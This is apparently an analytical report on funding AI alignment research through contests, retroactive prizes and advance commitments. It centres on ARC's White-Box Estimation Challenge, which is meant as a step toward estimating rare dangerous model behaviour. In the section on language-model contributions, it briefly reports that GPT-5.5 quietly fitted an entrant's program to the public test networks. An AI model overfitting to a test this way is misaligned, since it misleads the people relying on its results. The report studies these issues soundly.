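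This is a weaker answer to concerns about the judges, because if entries can't be graded by rule, the result depends even more on who grades them. A commenter who had worked on corrigibility associated Soares and Wentworth with the view that alignment requires a scientific revolution, and worried about how they would treat more modest proposals. The commenter thought that existing papers had mostly solved the technical side of corrigibility, and that the open problem was getting companies to use the methods. A judge who agreed with the commenter might have preferred very different entries.

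Soares commented favourably on both Thornley's and Snyder's entries, which won the largest awards for the shutdown problem. Thornley's theorems generalise results from Soares's own paper, so the praise for Thornley could reflect a bias towards Soares's framing of the problem. But an expert would also be expected to value an improvement on his own results. The organisers could have tested for bias by asking a second panel to score the same entries independently. Wide disagreement between the panels would have shown that the results depended heavily on the choice of judges. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) acknowledged on behalf of that contest's organisers that he could "easily imagine" a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

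Jan pointed out that adding respected outsiders to the panel would have been an easy precaution. He guessed that over 60% of the people in his lab would react badly to the existing panel. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers stayed away because of it.

### Finding people, spreading problems and producing results

Open contests have been more useful for finding people and spreading ideas than for producing results that sponsors could not have got otherwise. AI Alignment Awards said one of its main purposes was to find promising newcomers, and its judges rewarded understanding even when they doubted a proposal. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for an entry on goal misgeneralization because it showed an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem, although Wentworth said it was not "particularly promising". Sponsors can learn less about entrants from such essays, as from ELK proposals,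 now that language models can write them.

A contest is less useful for judging whether someone can carry out a long research programme. Kosoy organised ALTER's prize mainly to hire people who could work with little guidance. But *ALTER Israel 2023 mid year update* (2023) reports that the first person hired to work on her agenda had been less successful than hoped. Kosoy decided to give future researchers more guidance and to hire them only once she understood their concrete plans. A grant-maker could discuss such plans with applicants before committing money.

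ALTER's prize also required a high score. Four judges scored each finalist from 0 to 4, and an entry needed 12 of the 16 possible points to win. If one judge gave a zero, the other three all had to give full marks.

Grants and salaries kept the agenda going after the deadline. *ALTER Israel end of 2023 update* reports $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment, over six times the value of the prize. A related project hired Gergely Szucs and later Alex Appel, a former judge of the prize. Even so, Davidmanheim (2024), in *ALTER Israel*, described promising directions but "no additional concrete outputs" from that work over the previous half year. The failure to announce a winner may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of the mathematics as to the prize.

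Explaining a difficult idea is an easier task for a contest. Someone offered $500 for an account of part of Kosoy's agenda in the language of game theory, and others added $980. *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra Bayes in the* reports that no entry did exactly what was asked, but the sponsor paid 75% of the money to David Matolcsi for the best conceptual explanation they had seen. A sponsor who wants to understand an idea can judge an explanation by whether it helps, even if it doesn't follow the instructions.

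The Worldviews Contest also helped people argue more clearly. Its judges sometimes rewarded an essay for stating a case crisply even when they rejected its conclusion. One winner, Michael Cohen, later worked with Marcus Hutter to revise his essay on imitation learning. But Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views came from outside the contest, in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament tested whether people could persuade each other about existential risks. Open Philanthropy gave the institute a separate award of $75,000, more than any contest winner received. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future research.

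## Can a scored contest advance alignment theory?

The judges of the essay contests had to decide what each entry was worth. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, a computer does most of the judging. It scores programs on how accurately they estimate a random neural network's average output with limited computation. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC hopes programs can do better by working out the answer from the weights, an approach it calls mechanistic. But ARC allows any method, and the main prizes go to the most accurate programs.

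### Calculating an average instead of sampling it

Suppose a network has a single neuron, which receives a random number z from a standard bell curve and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Estimating its average output from 100 runs gives a typical error of about 0.058, and cutting that to 0.0058 takes 10,000 runs. But someone who knows the formula can calculate the average exactly, as 1/√(2π) or about 0.399, without running the neuron.

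The networks in the first prize round had 32 layers of 256 such neurons, each adding up the outputs of the previous layer with random weights. No exact formula is known for the averages in the last layer, because the numbers that reach the later layers are correlated and no longer follow a bell curve. ARC's own method approximates these averages by working out the cumulants of one layer (its averages, variances, correlations and measures of shape such as skewness) and using them to estimate those of the next. The method beats sampling in wide networks but breaks down as the number of layers grows.

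The computation limit in that round was enough to run each network about 65,000 times. The organisers used about 15,000 times as much computation to produce the reference answers. An entry's score is its average squared error in the last layer, so lower is better, and using less computation than the limit reduces the score somewhat.

### From random networks to dangerous behaviour

AIcrowd, the company that runs the challenge with ARC, asks on its contest page how to test a system "for behaviour it might never show you". If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The probability of dangerous behaviour is an average, with each dangerous output counting as 1 and every other output as 0. A method that calculates averages from a model's weights might therefore estimate this probability without anyone observing the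 behaviour.

Getting from the contest to estimating the probability that a model behaves dangerously would take many steps. ARC must first handle deep random networks, then adapt its methods to trained ones. It says even tiny trained networks are challenging. The methods must then work on enormous models and realistic inputs. Somebody must define "dangerous" precisely enough to calculate its probability. The estimates must also be extremely accurate, because an error of one in a thousand would be harmless in a typical average but far larger than a one-in-a-billion risk. If each of these five steps had an independent 70% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed would be about 17%.

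ARC had a practical reason to start with random networks, even though they are far from its goal. If the contest used trained networks, entrants could train a predictor on many examples beforehand and score well without analysing anything. Random networks make this harder, though some entrants still trained predictors.

### The prizes and the rounds

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for phase 1 and $100,000 for phase 2. In both phases, 80% of the money rewards accuracy, and the rest goes to the best algorithmic idea, which ARC chooses at its discretion.

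| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | From 28 May | 18 June to 10 August | 18 August to 17 October |
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 8 | 32 | 16 |
| Prizes for accuracy | None | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 |
| Prize for the best algorithmic idea | None | $10,000 | $20,000 |

### Sampling did best in phase 1

The leading programs in the warm-up seemed to ARC to be variants of its own cumulant method, combined with small trained networks. ARC then made the contest's networks four times deeper, expecting this to favour more sophisticated analysis. But the best methods in phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

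The entrants had found much better ways to sample. Doubling every number in an input to one of these networks exactly doubles the output, so a program can account for the input's length exactly and average only over its direction (skibidi toilet, 2026, *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*). Several entrants replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, spread very evenly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling, partly because the method used less computation. Its error was 2.7 times lower.

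*A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the public write-ups, describes a theorem from this work that no other fixed set of directions of the same size, with non-negative weights, can improve on this one by more than about 0.02%, by a standard measure of error for very wide networks. Other entrants therefore have little to gain from looking for better fixed sets. The theorem is about sampling, which is the approach ARC least wanted to learn about.

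Entrants also learned a lot about ARC's preferred approach, mostly about its limits. Simple versions that track only averages and correlations stopped improving at an error of about 9 × 10⁻⁷, however much computation they had, while good sampling programs reached about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The simple versions make a small error in each of the 32 layers and carry it into the next, so the errors accumulate. One entrant tested how much better such a method could get by giving it the true averages and correlations at every layer. Even then, it would have placed only about fifth on the public leaderboard.

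Another entrant compared a simple calculation with ordinary sampling on networks of different shapes, giving both methods the same small amount of computation. In networks 64 neurons wide, sampling matched the calculation before 24 layers, but in networks 1,024 wide it did so only at 48 layers or more. The two were about equal for the shape used in phase 1. AIcrowd said it made the networks wider and shallower for phase 2 to make cumulant methods more competitive, and this result supports that decision. But entrants no longer relied on ordinary sampling, and the best sampling programs, unlike the simple calculation, also benefit from more computation.

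One entrant also found that multiplying the calculation's answer by 0.992 cut its error by about two thirds. Two others found nearly the same number using different methods, but nobody has explained why it works. An explanation might show how errors in successive layers interact, which is closer to what ARC wants than another improvement in sampling.

### Gaming the score

A scoring program needs an exact measure of computation, because entrants can win money by exploiting any gap in it. AIcrowd's tool counted arithmetic only if entrants used its own functions. In phase 1, entrants could do arithmetic elsewhere, but the time it took counted against them. Phase 2 banned this, limited each program to 0.4 seconds per network for bookkeeping outside the tool, and lowered the submission limit from 50 to 10 per team per day. Automated checks now examine every submission, and people review whatever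 those checks cannot settle.

The counter also had faults. One entrant, mliston, discovered that for one operation it counted multiplications but not additions, which let a program use roughly twice as many samples. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, mliston's best public score used this fault. The entrant disclosed the fault, called the score invalid and selected other submissions for the final evaluation.

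marius_binner (2026), in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, noticed a different problem. The leaderboard used 50 public networks, and the organisers ran each submission on 50 private ones as well. One submission used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. It looked as if somebody had tailored the program to the public networks. AIcrowd replied that only a re-run on freshly generated networks would decide the prizes. A program that had memorised the public answers would gain nothing from them there.

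The two best public scores in phase 1 were about 60 and 1,000 times better than those of the leading entrants who had explained their methods. Other people wrote many pages trying to work out how these scores were achieved, and ruled out every method they knew. Then a final rescoring removed both entries. This doesn't prove that anyone cheated, since a fault in the counter could have produced the scores by accident. But if no real method produced them, most of the analysis was wasted.

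Fixing faults creates more work for the organisers. AIcrowd's *Feedback & Suggestions* (2026) explains that they had to re-evaluate all earlier submissions after an early change to how the counter divided up time. They planned another round of fixes and re-evaluations before the end of phase 2. A scored contest spares its sponsor the cost of judging hundreds of essays but adds some of the cost of running a secure testing service.

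### Who kept quiet?

One entrant found that 864 of 1,405 graded submissions from phase 1, or 61%, had scored better than the entrant's own. Nearly all of the 864 came without a public explanation. That figure overstates the number of competitors who published nothing, because a team could make up to 50 submissions a day. But the top entries had no write-ups either, including the one that took first place on the public board after the two suspicious entries disappeared. That entry's error was about a fifth that of the best fixed sets of directions. If the score is genuine, the most useful idea in phase 1 may be unpublished.

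Leading contestants had good reason to keep their methods private, because phase 2 began soon after phase 1 and offered twice the prize money. Suppose publishing a method would cut its inventor's chance of winning the $50,000 first prize from 40% to 25%. Publishing would then cost the inventor an average of $7,500 in prize money. AIcrowd offered separate awards for helpful public contributions, but these were typically worth $500 to $5,000.

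AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says that winners must release their code under an open-source licence or forfeit the prize to the next team. But an entrant who finishes fourth with an original idea can keep it secret. Entrants for the algorithmic prize could also email their write-ups privately to the organisers, so ARC may have learned more than the public did.

### Is secrecy bad for a contest?

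Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu showed in *Contests for Experimentation* (2017) that a sponsor can sometimes benefit from hiding whether anyone has succeeded. They studied contests in which nobody knows whether the goal is achievable. Each failure makes researchers more pessimistic, and hearing that their rivals have also failed makes them even more so.

Suppose two researchers think there is a 50% chance that a conjecture has a proof they could find. If it does, each attempt has a 60% chance of finding it. An attempt costs $9,000, the prize is $100,000, and each researcher has time for two attempts. The sponsor announces any success immediately and pays whoever succeeds first. If both researchers fail at the first attempt, each can infer from the lack of an announcement that the other failed too, and their estimate that a findable proof exists drops to 14%. Even with no rival,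 another attempt would be worth only about $8,300, which is less than it costs, so both give up.

Now suppose that the sponsor announces no results until the deadline, then divides the prize equally among those who succeeded. A researcher who has failed once doesn't know how the other has done, and still thinks there is a 29% chance that a findable proof exists. The winner may have to share the money, but a second attempt is worth about $9,900, so both researchers try again. The chance that at least one of them finds a proof rises from 42% to 49%.

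Halac, Kartik and Liu found that a sponsor must both hide successes and share the prize among the winners to do better than with an ordinary public race. Concealing a success until the deadline also delays everyone who could have used it, which matters in alignment.

Their model covers news of a success but not disclosure of the method behind it. The White-Box Estimation Challenge revealed scores immediately while letting entrants hide their methods. A rival's excellent score could encourage other entrants by showing that greater accuracy was possible, but it also lowered their chance of winning and gave them no information about how to improve. The two scores that AIcrowd later removed may have had all these effects without reflecting any real advance.

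Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani ran a field experiment on the effects of sharing methods, in which 733 people in matched groups worked on the same computational biology problem. In some groups, people could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest, and in others the solutions stayed secret until the end. Openness reduced participation, effort and the variety of approaches, but average performance was higher because people concentrated on improving the approaches that already worked best.

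Phase 1 offers some evidence that reusing published work helps. The entrant pranay212 combined one team's published method for saving computation with a set of evenly spread directions like those in other teams' write-ups, and achieved an error 29% lower than the best in any previously published write-up. However, this was a single case, and nobody randomly assigned entrants to read the write-ups.

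The expected benefit of secrecy, a wider range of ideas, is harder to see. At least four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, two of them independently before the survey appeared. One entrant suspected that language models were part of the reason. If entrants all ask the same few models for ideas, secrecy will duplicate work without broadening the search.

The break between phases was a useful compromise for ARC because teams could explore separately in phase 1 and build on each other's work in phase 2. A sponsor could increase this sharing by requiring every team above a certain score to publish its method before entering the second round. Boudreau and Lakhani's results suggest that some people would then stay away or work less hard. The requirement would probably still be worthwhile when the sponsor mainly wants ideas that other researchers can use.

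### What language models contributed

ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to learn whether the models could make progress on problems with a clear score. Many entrants relied on them heavily. One wrote that they had not edited a line of code by hand during the competition, and another listed Claude Opus 5 as a co-author. A third said AI agents had done most of the work, including the work that moved their entry up 10 to 15 places on the leaderboard, and that they felt "kind of worthless" by comparison.

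This makes a good score weak evidence that the entrant understands the problem, so the contest is less useful for recruiting than ARC's 2022 prize was. But it produces more experiments for the money. The public leaderboard listed at least 147 entries. If each took 20 hours of somebody's time, phase 1 cost about $17 an hour in prizes, compared with the $250 assumed earlier for a Resolution researcher. Entrants also paid for their own AI subscriptions.

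Running many experiments did not guarantee that entrants understood their results. One team ran roughly 90 experiments on a program built around a learned component, then found that deleting the component, which used 61% of the program's computation, hardly changed the predictions. In another case, GPT-5.5 fitted a program to the public test networks, and the entrant discovered this only because a second model checked the work. A third entrant reported that 113 of 396 recorded findings corrected earlier conclusions.

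A well-tested score helps because a wrong explanation cannot make a program more accurate on fresh networks, but the score does not show which explanation of a successful program is right. In its prize guidelines, the Alignment Research Center therefore asks entrants to disclose any unchecked explanation that came from a model. It also warns that it may skip submissions that confidently state dubious claims, though someone at the center still has to judge which claims are dubious.

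### Did the discretionary prize fix the score?

ARC added the algorithmic prize because a program could score well even if people learned little from it. One entrant improved a score by 7.5% just by rearranging the arithmetic, with almost no change in accuracy. People put a lot of effort into such improvements when most of the prize money depended on them, as the model of the salaried theorist would predict.

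The discretionary prize encouraged people to explain their work. Fourteen new public write-ups and related posts appeared between 14 and 18 August, around the deadline for phase 1 explanations, and many described failed approaches in detail. Contestants had no scoring incentive to publish these failures, although doing so can save other researchers months of work. The awards for public contributions probably also encouraged these posts.

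The contest was less well designed to reward good ideas that scored badly. ARC planned to start by reading the technical write-ups of roughly the ten highest-scoring submissions, and possibly more. It wanted the entry whose new mechanistic ideas had most improved performance over known methods.

A judge who read only the top ten entries would have missed one from Team Puffi that was close to what ARC said it wanted. The entry was almost purely mechanistic. It used a technique from cosmology to summarise how errors in different neurons vary together, and on a test set of 30 networks it had 77% less error than a version of ARC's own method. But it still had about eight times the error of good sampling, and its official score was 18 times worse than that of the team's other entry.

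The team's other entry used sampling for its main estimate and a mechanistic calculation to correct it. The calculation predicted the averages in the ninth layer, and their difference from the sampled averages gave a rough estimate of the likely error in the final answer. The correction reduced the final error by 17.6% (95% confidence interval 7.8% to 26.3%). This entry fits ARC's criteria much better, because the mechanistic idea measurably improved a competitive program. The prize could thus correct the score's bias toward tuning over ideas, but only among programs that already scored well.

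ARC could have promised to read a random sample of lower-ranked write-ups, or set up a separate ranking for programs that do no sampling. The second option would need a definition of sampling that entrants could not evade. Even the fixed set of directions arguably counts as calculation, since it involves no randomness.

Instead, the organisers changed the task so that the methods ARC wanted would be more likely to win. This was probably a stronger correction than the algorithmic prize, because it affected the $80,000 for accuracy in phase 2 as well as the $20,000 for ideas. It also made the contest's networks closer in shape to real models. GPT-3's width is 128 times its depth, compared with 64 times in phase 2 and eight in phase 1.

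Phase 2 closed on 17 October. An entrant gave 15 November as the date for announcing the winners, and AIcrowd also plans a report classifying the entrants' methods. A win for cumulant methods would show that people can improve these methods when the score rewards it. It would be weaker evidence for ARC's broader belief that cumulant methods will eventually beat sampling, because the organisers chose the shape of the networks partly to help these methods.

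## Can a prize or commitment reward work whose value shows only years later?

ARC plans to pay the winners of its challenge soon after scoring their programs, but it may take years to learn whether better estimates of random networks help make AI safe. An advance commitment lets a sponsor wait for evidence that the work is useful before paying. The best-documented example was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that in 2007 was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, by the World Health Organization's estimate.

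### Promising to buy a vaccine

Drug companies earn little from selling vaccines to poor countries, and they also face a hold-up problem. A company will invest only if it expects a price that covers its research and its factory. But once it has built the factory, buyers can bargain the price down to barely above the cost of making each dose, because the company would rather accept that than sell nothing. A company that foresees this will build a small factory or none. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents the advance market commitment as a solution, since donors commit before the company invests. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the terms: donors pay a premium on the first doses, and in exchange companies agree to keep supplying the vaccine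 for years at a lower price.

Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for the pneumococcal vaccine in 2007. Kremer, Levin and Snyder describe the terms in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). Gavi, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, offered ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose, and expected the eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a given share of those doses would get the same share of the donors' money, as an extra payment on its early sales. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the expected need, which entitled each to $225 million on top of the ordinary price.

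The donors linked the money to promised capacity because, with a fixed bonus per dose, a lone supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, only more slowly.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, which were receiving more than 160 million doses a year. Kremer and colleagues report an estimate that it has saved 700,000 lives. At the programme's initial prices, the vaccine cost about $83 for each year of healthy life gained.

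### How much did the promise add?

Companies were already running late-stage trials of suitable vaccines when the donors made their pledge, so they might have supplied poor countries anyway. Kremer and colleagues, who served on the expert group that helped design the programme, accept that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price.

Their best evidence compares the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi helped countries buy over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had caught up as slowly, 67 million fewer infants would have received the vaccine. By this estimate, the commitment accounts for less than half of the more than 150 million children immunised. But the two vaccines may have differed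 in other ways, such as how hard they were to manufacture. Unjournal, which publishes outside evaluations of research, suggested further robustness checks on the estimates.

Kremer and colleagues argue that the commitment was worthwhile even if there was only a small chance that it sped up vaccination, because the vaccine does so much good for its price. A sponsor of alignment theory can't easily make this argument, since nobody has a cost-effectiveness figure for a theorem comparable to the vaccine's $83.

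Activists objected that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that the donors had to offer enough to make companies take part. That could be well above the manufacturing cost, because companies also had to pay for factories and feared that richer countries would demand the same discount. On their assumptions, offering $2 would have been worse if it carried even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, since both kept supplying the vaccine when the price fell to $2.90. Similarly, if going without a theorem would be far worse for a sponsor than overpaying for it, the sponsor should err on the side of a generous offer.

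### Close and distant targets

Kremer and colleagues describe the pneumococcal vaccine as a technologically close target. Economists had first proposed advance market commitments for more distant ones, such as a malaria vaccine. The main task for a close target is to get companies to build enough capacity, and donors can read the trial results but don't know the companies' costs. For a distant target, the main task is research, and scientists know far more than donors about which approaches might work.

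Donors also can't predict what a distant product will be like. It might meet every technical requirement and still be unwanted. Kremer and colleagues would guard against this by having countries pay part of the price, which shows that they want the product. Reserving money for later suppliers encourages competition for a close target, but they warn that it weakens the incentive to be first when the target is distant.

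Politics tends to favour near-term goals. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than a scientist with an early idea, and politicians gain little from a success that comes after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues suggest announcing several commitments at once, some for near-term goals and some for distant ones.

ARC's scored task is a relatively near goal, because entrants can see how well existing methods perform and try to improve on them. A guarantee that a training method produces honest models is further off, and researchers don't yet know what form it would take.

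### Theory has no doses to count

The vaccine contracts depended on counting doses, and a theorem has no equivalent unit. It also has no factory to enlarge, and its price needs no cap because anyone can copy it for free. Advance market commitments suit AI safety hardware better. Delaney proposes one for a set number of devices that would let data centres run AI models but not train them. Officials could test the devices and count how many they had bought.

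For theory, the nearest substitute for a sale is adoption by an AI developer. A sponsor could promise $1 million for any published result that a leading company relies on within five years when deciding whether to release a model. This would work somewhat like the countries' copayments, because a company that devotes engineers' time and computing power to a method presumably finds it useful.

But the condition would give the company power over the researcher's payment. It could demand half of the $1 million in return for adopting the method, which is the hold-up problem again. It might use a method without telling anyone, or make token use of one its own staff invented. A company may also adopt a method for the wrong reasons. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* warns that developers might adopt research in a way that makes their AI systems seem open to correction when they are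 not. And some of the most useful theory shows that a method can't work. If a company drops a plan because of an impossibility theorem, the sponsor has no adoption to observe.

A jury that met years later could reward such a theorem. The sponsor would promise a fixed sum now, and in five years the jury would divide it among the results that had turned out to matter most. The jury would know which definitions other researchers had built on and which had led nowhere, but it might not know how much credit theory deserved. If advanced AI systems behave well in 2031, they might have behaved well without any of the theorems, and the jury would have no better counterfactual than the vaccine's evaluators had.

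Judging work years later improves researchers' incentives only if they can partly predict which work will be useful. Suppose one kind of theorem takes three months to prove and has a 10% chance of turning out to be useful, while another takes six months and has a 30% chance. A sponsor that pays for every theorem on delivery will get the quick kind, because a researcher can prove two of them in six months and be paid twice. A sponsor that pays only for useful theorems will get the slower kind, because six months of work then brings an average of 0.3 payments instead of 0.2. If researchers had no idea which kind was more likely to be useful, they would keep proving the quick kind, and judging later would only make their income less certain.

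### What does a five-year wait cost?

A researcher who would accept $1 million today will want more if the money comes later. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year needs 1.1⁵ times as much after five years, or $1.61 million, even if the payment is certain. Meanwhile the sponsor can invest. If it earns 20% a year, it needs to set aside only $1.61 million ÷ 1.2⁵, or about $0.65 million. In general, the sponsor must set aside

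$1 million × ((1 + r)/(1 + g))⁵,

where r is the researcher's discount rate and g is the sponsor's rate of return.

| Researcher's discount rate | Sponsor's return | Prize needed in five years | Amount to set aside now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | $1.61m | $1.32m |
| 10% | 10% | $1.61m | $1.00m |
| 10% | 20% | $1.61m | $0.65m |
| 30% | 10% | $3.71m | $2.3m |
| 30% | 20% | $3.71m | $1.49m |

Delaney thinks late payment could more than double what a donor's money buys. If the donor waits five years and the researcher discounts future payment at 10% a year, this would require investment returns of more than 26% a year. At a 20% return, the money buys about one and a half times as much as it would if paid now.

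The reply to Delaney compared the donor's investment returns with the researcher's, but a researcher may also need the money sooner. A graduate student who borrows on a credit card to pay rent may discount future money at 30% a year, regardless of stock market returns. Paying that student late is expensive even if the donor earns 20% in the meantime. Late payment saves money mainly when the researcher already has savings or a salary, so a sponsor that relies on it will tend to attract established researchers.

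Beliefs about AI also affect the discount rate. Someone who sees a 10% chance each year of a catastrophe, or of some other upheaval that makes the prize worthless, needs $2.73 million in five years instead of $1.61 million. At that price, even a sponsor that earns 20% a year would save nothing by paying late. Such beliefs are common among people who work on alignment, so a late prize may appeal least to those most worried about the problem.

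Even a short wait reduces a prize's value. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits two years before it considers paying its $1 million prize, which makes the prize worth about $830,000 to a winner who discounts at 10% a year.

These figures assume the sponsor is certain to pay. A researcher who sees only an 80% chance of payment will want about $2 million instead of $1.61 million. High returns usually come with risk, so a donor who counts on 20% a year may not have the money when the prize falls due. If the sponsor must keep the money in safe investments earning 4%, it has to set aside $1.32 million, which is more than paying the researcher now would cost.

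### When the sponsor disappears

In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced AI essay prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that changed its views. It estimated a 15% chance that humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI, assuming that somebody developed such AI by 2070. Anyone who persuaded it to lower that figure to 7%, or raise it to 35%, would win $500,000. Because entrants might doubt that a funder would admit to such a large mistake, an independent panel of people with excellent forecasting records would look for deserving entries that had not won a prize.

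That panel protected entrants from unfair judging, but it could not ensure they would be paid if the prize's funder went bankrupt. FTX collapsed in November, six weeks before the deadline. The fund's staff resigned, and Nick Beckstead, who had helped launch the prize, wrote that payment now seemed "very unlikely".

One entrant had spent a couple of weeks on research and had planned to spend five more, according to *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced*. When somebody suggested that other funders should rescue the prize, someone replying in *Question just to double-check* asked why the prize mattered more than the Future Fund's other obligations. Entrants had a weak claim because nobody had won yet, so nobody could say how much the fund owed them. Grants were not entirely safe either, since some researchers never received promised money and others tried to return grants before anyone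 could order them to. But researchers who had received a grant had at least been able to start work with an income.

Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest partly replaced the lost prize funding. An entrant commenting on *Will AI Worldview Prize Funding Be Replaced* had asked for more and smaller prizes, because the $1.5 million prize depended on a change of mind that had always seemed unlikely. The entrant proposed three main prizes of $100,000 to $250,000 and ten of $50,000, for a total of $1 million. Under such a plan, a new sponsor would also know exactly how much it would have to pay.

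A sponsor can make its promise more credible by giving the money to an independent organisation before announcing the prize. Delaney recommends a reputable vehicle with a very low risk of bankruptcy. The safest vehicle holds cash or government bonds, so the sponsor gives up the high returns that made late payment attractive. A sponsor that keeps the money in fast-growing shares could offer a fraction of the portfolio instead of a fixed sum, but the researcher would then share the risk of a crash.

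### Rewarding work that already exists

A retroactive prize needs no promise, so it avoids most of these problems, but it encourages new work only if researchers come to expect more such prizes. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, is trying to build that expectation. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), Harms promised at least $200,000 for that year's corrigibility grants and prizes, split about equally between the two. Prizes need no application, and the same work can win more than once, possibly in different years.

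Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers in July, mostly to learn how to run the process, according to the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund*. Another $48,000 followed in September, and Harms hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, counts about two dozen winners in the first two rounds, an average of roughly $3,000 each. The largest September award described there, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for a paper on constructing goals that accept updates. Harms admits missing the paper when it came out the year before. Because the prize was retroactive, Harms could still reward the paper, which a grant-maker that looked only at new work would have continued to miss.

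Harms calls the September awards more ad hoc than intended and says they reflect one person's judgement. The hope is that prizes will become "regular, predictable, and large" enough for many researchers to aim at them, but they are still far from that. A researcher might see a 50% chance that the fund will still exist when a new paper is ready, and a 10% chance of then winning $14,000. The expected prize is $700, which is less than three hours' work at the $250 an hour assumed earlier for Resolution's researchers. If the fund could guarantee its survival and a top prize of $100,000, the same 10% chance would be worth $10,000, or a full week's work.

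A sponsor could therefore get more from the same money by committing to several annual rounds. It could also publish its reasons for each award, so that researchers learn what it values. Both steps would make a retroactive prize more like an advance commitment, but nobody would have to define the winning result beforehand.

Harms deliberately passed over several leading contributors to the subject, including Christiano, Soares and Wentworth, in favour of people who had not yet "made it". That is a sensible way to spend a small budget, but as a permanent rule it would weaken the incentive to do work of lasting value, because a researcher whose theorem turned out to be very important after ten years would probably be too successful by then to qualify.

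Larger experiments with retroactive funding have not settled how to do it well. Schemes for supporting shared software on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, have paid out more than $150 million, some of it retroactively. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, written after six years of these schemes, lists when to pay and how to measure results among the main unsolved problems. Theory should be harder to judge than software, because software has users.

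Good past work already gives most researchers a reward other than a prize, a better chance of getting their next grant. Hudson's new research group got a $20,000 grant from Harms's fund, more than the prize. Such a grant rewards past work and pays for new work, but it doesn't help someone who wants to leave the field or has no new project to propose.

### Investors who can wait

Harms would also like investors to pay researchers early in return for a share of any later prize. This resembles an impact certificate, a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work. To a researcher who discounts at 30% a year, a guaranteed $1.61 million in five years is worth $430,000 today. To an investor who discounts at 10%, it is worth $1 million. If the investor buys the claim for $700,000, both gain, and the sponsor doesn't have to raise the prize to $3.71 million to make it worth $1 million to the researcher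 today.

But the investor has to judge which researchers are likely to win and whether the sponsor will pay. A private investor may be willing to do this for a series of large, guaranteed prizes. The investigation would cost more than the investor could hope to earn from a $14,000 prize offered by a fund with an uncertain future.

### Paying in stages

The sponsor can also provide the early money itself. Suppose it pays $600,000 now to the researcher who discounts at 30%, and promises another $1.49 million in five years, which the researcher values at $400,000 today. If the sponsor earns 10%, the package costs it $1.52 million in present value, compared with $2.3 million if it pays everything at the end. The package still includes a large reward for work that proves useful. But the sponsor must now choose whom to fund, as any grant-maker does.

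Vaccine donors also combined the two kinds of funding. Kremer and colleagues describe advance commitments as a supplement to direct research funding, and the Serum Institute of India, whose vaccine qualified in 2019, had received substantial direct support. In *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025) studied this case and Operation Warp Speed, the US COVID-19 vaccine programme. They too concluded that such commitments are promising but need to be combined with other measures.

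Some newer schemes pay at intermediate stages. According to *Beyond the Endless Frontier*, the US National Science Foundation has proposed a programme called *Tech Labs* that would give full-time research teams "milestone-based funding" and freedom in how they work. The programme is meant to help bring new technologies to market, and a working prototype is a natural milestone for that. In theoretical research, a milestone that requires early success would push researchers towards familiar methods, as Manso's model predicts. A sponsor could instead make the next payment when the researcher gives a clear account of what they tried, including why an approach failed.

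A contest can serve as the first stage of funding. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* invites research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of 1 May 2027. It offers a first prize of $20,000, two other prizes, follow-on funding, and places for finalists at a workshop. The judges can reward a promising start without deciding what it will be worth in five years, and they can question the finalists at the workshop before anyone commits more money.

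### Should a sponsor wait for better AI?

Harms planned to use grants to start new projects and retroactive prizes to add money once the results looked good. Better AI might improve the prizes by helping to judge the results, as Delaney suggests. Harms has already used Claude as a second judge, though of grant applications rather than results. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* reports that the two disagreed about 21% of applicants and that Harms mostly came to agree with Claude. Only the outcomes of the projects can show whether Claude was right.
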